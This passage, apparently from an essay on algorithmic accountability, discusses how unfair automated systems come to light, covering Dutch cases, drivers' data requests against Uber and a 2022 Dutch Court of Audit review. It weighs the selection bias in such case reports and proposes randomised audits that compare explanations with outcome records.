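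Case reports are good evidence of how people expose unfair systems. Explanations helped most when the model used something that people could immediately recognise as illegitimate, and least when each input looked reasonable and the harm was in the aggregate outcomes. In nearly every case, exposing the unfairness also required someone with access, skill and time, and usually an organisation, as with the drivers' data requests that led to the fine on Uber.

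These cases cannot show how often explanation would have helped, because the systems that become known are not a representative sample. If a developer uses an explanation to find a bad input and removes it before launch, newspapers do not report it. Reporters who request data will mostly find the kinds of unfairness that show up in data. Many of the best-documented cases are Dutch, which may be more because Dutch journalists and inspectors are persistent than because Dutch software is unusually bad. Access to information is uneven even in the Netherlands. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, asked the ten largest Dutch cities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline for answering.

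A sample that does not start from scandals would be better evidence. The Dutch Court of Audit took a step in that direction in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), for which it selected nine government algorithms itself and found that six failed its standards. The sample was small, though, and an algorithm can fail an audit without treating people unfairly. To measure what these cases leave open, an auditor could choose systems at random, give one team only the explanations and another only the outcome records, and compare what each team finds.
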